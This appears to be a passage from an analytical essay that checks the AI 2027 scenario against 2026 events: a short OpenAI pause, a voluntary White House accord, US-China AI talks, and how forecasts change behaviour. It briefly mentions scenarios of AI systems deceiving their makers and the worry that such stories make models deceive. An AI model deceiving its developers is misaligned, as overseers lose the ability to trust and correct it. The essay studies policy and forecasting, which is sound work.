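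OpenAI paused during a very close race. If its lead was at most two months, even a two-week pause could use up a quarter of that lead. This counts against the assumption that competition makes every pause impossible.

But the pauses were short. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. Anthropic and Google had released new models too. OpenAI's behaviour so far looks most like the fictional chief executive's compromise in AI 2027, which was to add safeguards and carry on. OpenAI also paused in response to incidents that outsiders already knew about or could easily have discovered. Its decision is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do if the only evidence against its system were circumstantial and secret, as in the scenario.

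The White House also acted earlier than in AI 2027, but much less forcefully. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, unlike the decisions of the committee in the scenario.

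Companies have since gone a little further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported that by early December, OpenAI had allowed in some form of embedded outside evaluators and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said what he wanted AI legislation to include. Some members of Congress want much more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump still opposes rules that would "stifle" the technology.

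Other forecasts of government action remain unresolved. The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment, noted that the national-security agencies were becoming more involved but that no such project existed yet.

AI 2027 also has a chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI work and makes computing power a high priority. In August the authors judged that this had not happened, although they admitted that they were not experts on China. They still thought their estimates of China's share of computing power (about 12 per cent) and its technical lag (about six months) were reasonable.

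AI 2027's largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey question its writers had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though they think AI has become more prominent and that they may have picked a poor measure. If the survey is right, a strategy that relies on public pressure to slow companies down has less support than the scenario suggests.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

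The US and Chinese governments did agree in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that they were negotiating about superintelligence in the sense AI strategists use.

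Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to lead the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Players in RAND's exercises had wanted a channel of this kind. It is useful only if each government believes the other's warnings, and it would be better to find out whether they do before a crisis.

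Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control. But VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI mistakes could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, the two governments may find it hard to say which decisions a person has to make.

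The dialogue weakens the claim that the two governments would never discuss AI risks, but it provides little evidence that they would accept a deal like the one in AI 2040. Neither government has accepted a restriction that would require it to give up much, and Bessent said that the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A fourth meeting between the two presidents was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A small joint test of inspection equipment would be a much better signpost than another statement of principle.

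### When officials read the scenario

A scenario about AI can affect the outcome it describes by changing what people do about AI. Researchers call this reflexivity, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the problems with forecasting AGI. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

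A successful warning can therefore look like a false alarm. Suppose a scenario's author correctly gives a disaster a 40 per cent chance if nobody acts, and publishing the scenario has a 50 per cent chance of persuading governments to take measures that reduce the risk to 10 per cent. The overall chance of disaster then falls to 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1). The disaster probably won't happen, and critics will say the author was wrong.

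A scenario can also make the outcome it describes more likely. If it had an even chance of persuading a government to race, and racing raised the risk to 60 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 50 per cent. An official might finish AI 2027 worried mainly about China's two-month lag. An investor might conclude that AI companies will soon be very valuable and fund them to go faster. AI 2027 denies in a footnote that it mixed prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but readers can react in these ways whatever its purpose.

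Another version of this worry is that an AI model trained on stories about machines deceiving their makers might become more likely to deceive its own. The AI Futures Project responded in a July 2025 post, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Even if the group is right not to worry, an AI company could reduce the risk with little effort by leaving such stories out of its training data.

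A scenario's influence is hard to measure. Vance's reading of AI 2027 came before the White House accord and the talks with China, but so did the attack on Hugging Face, which is a more obvious cause of both. To show that the scenario mattered, a historian would need evidence such as memos that use its arguments, or testimony from officials about what they would have done without it.

Reflexivity also makes forecasts harder to score. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what would happen if AI progress went as fast as technically possible, after finding that its forecasters had treated possible slowdowns inconsistently. That makes the forecasts clearer, but if superintelligence doesn't arrive by the forecast date, the forecasters can blame any slowdown. Someone scoring the forecasts can partly correct for this by recording each pause and estimating how much delay it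 caused. For example, OpenAI's two-week pause in August could not by itself explain a two-year delay.

Authors can also include their readers in the story. They could write one version in which the president reads the scenario and seeks a treaty, and another in which he orders American companies to go faster after reading it. If the second seems more believable, they should think carefully about what to publish, and perhaps put the case for a treaty before the account of the race.
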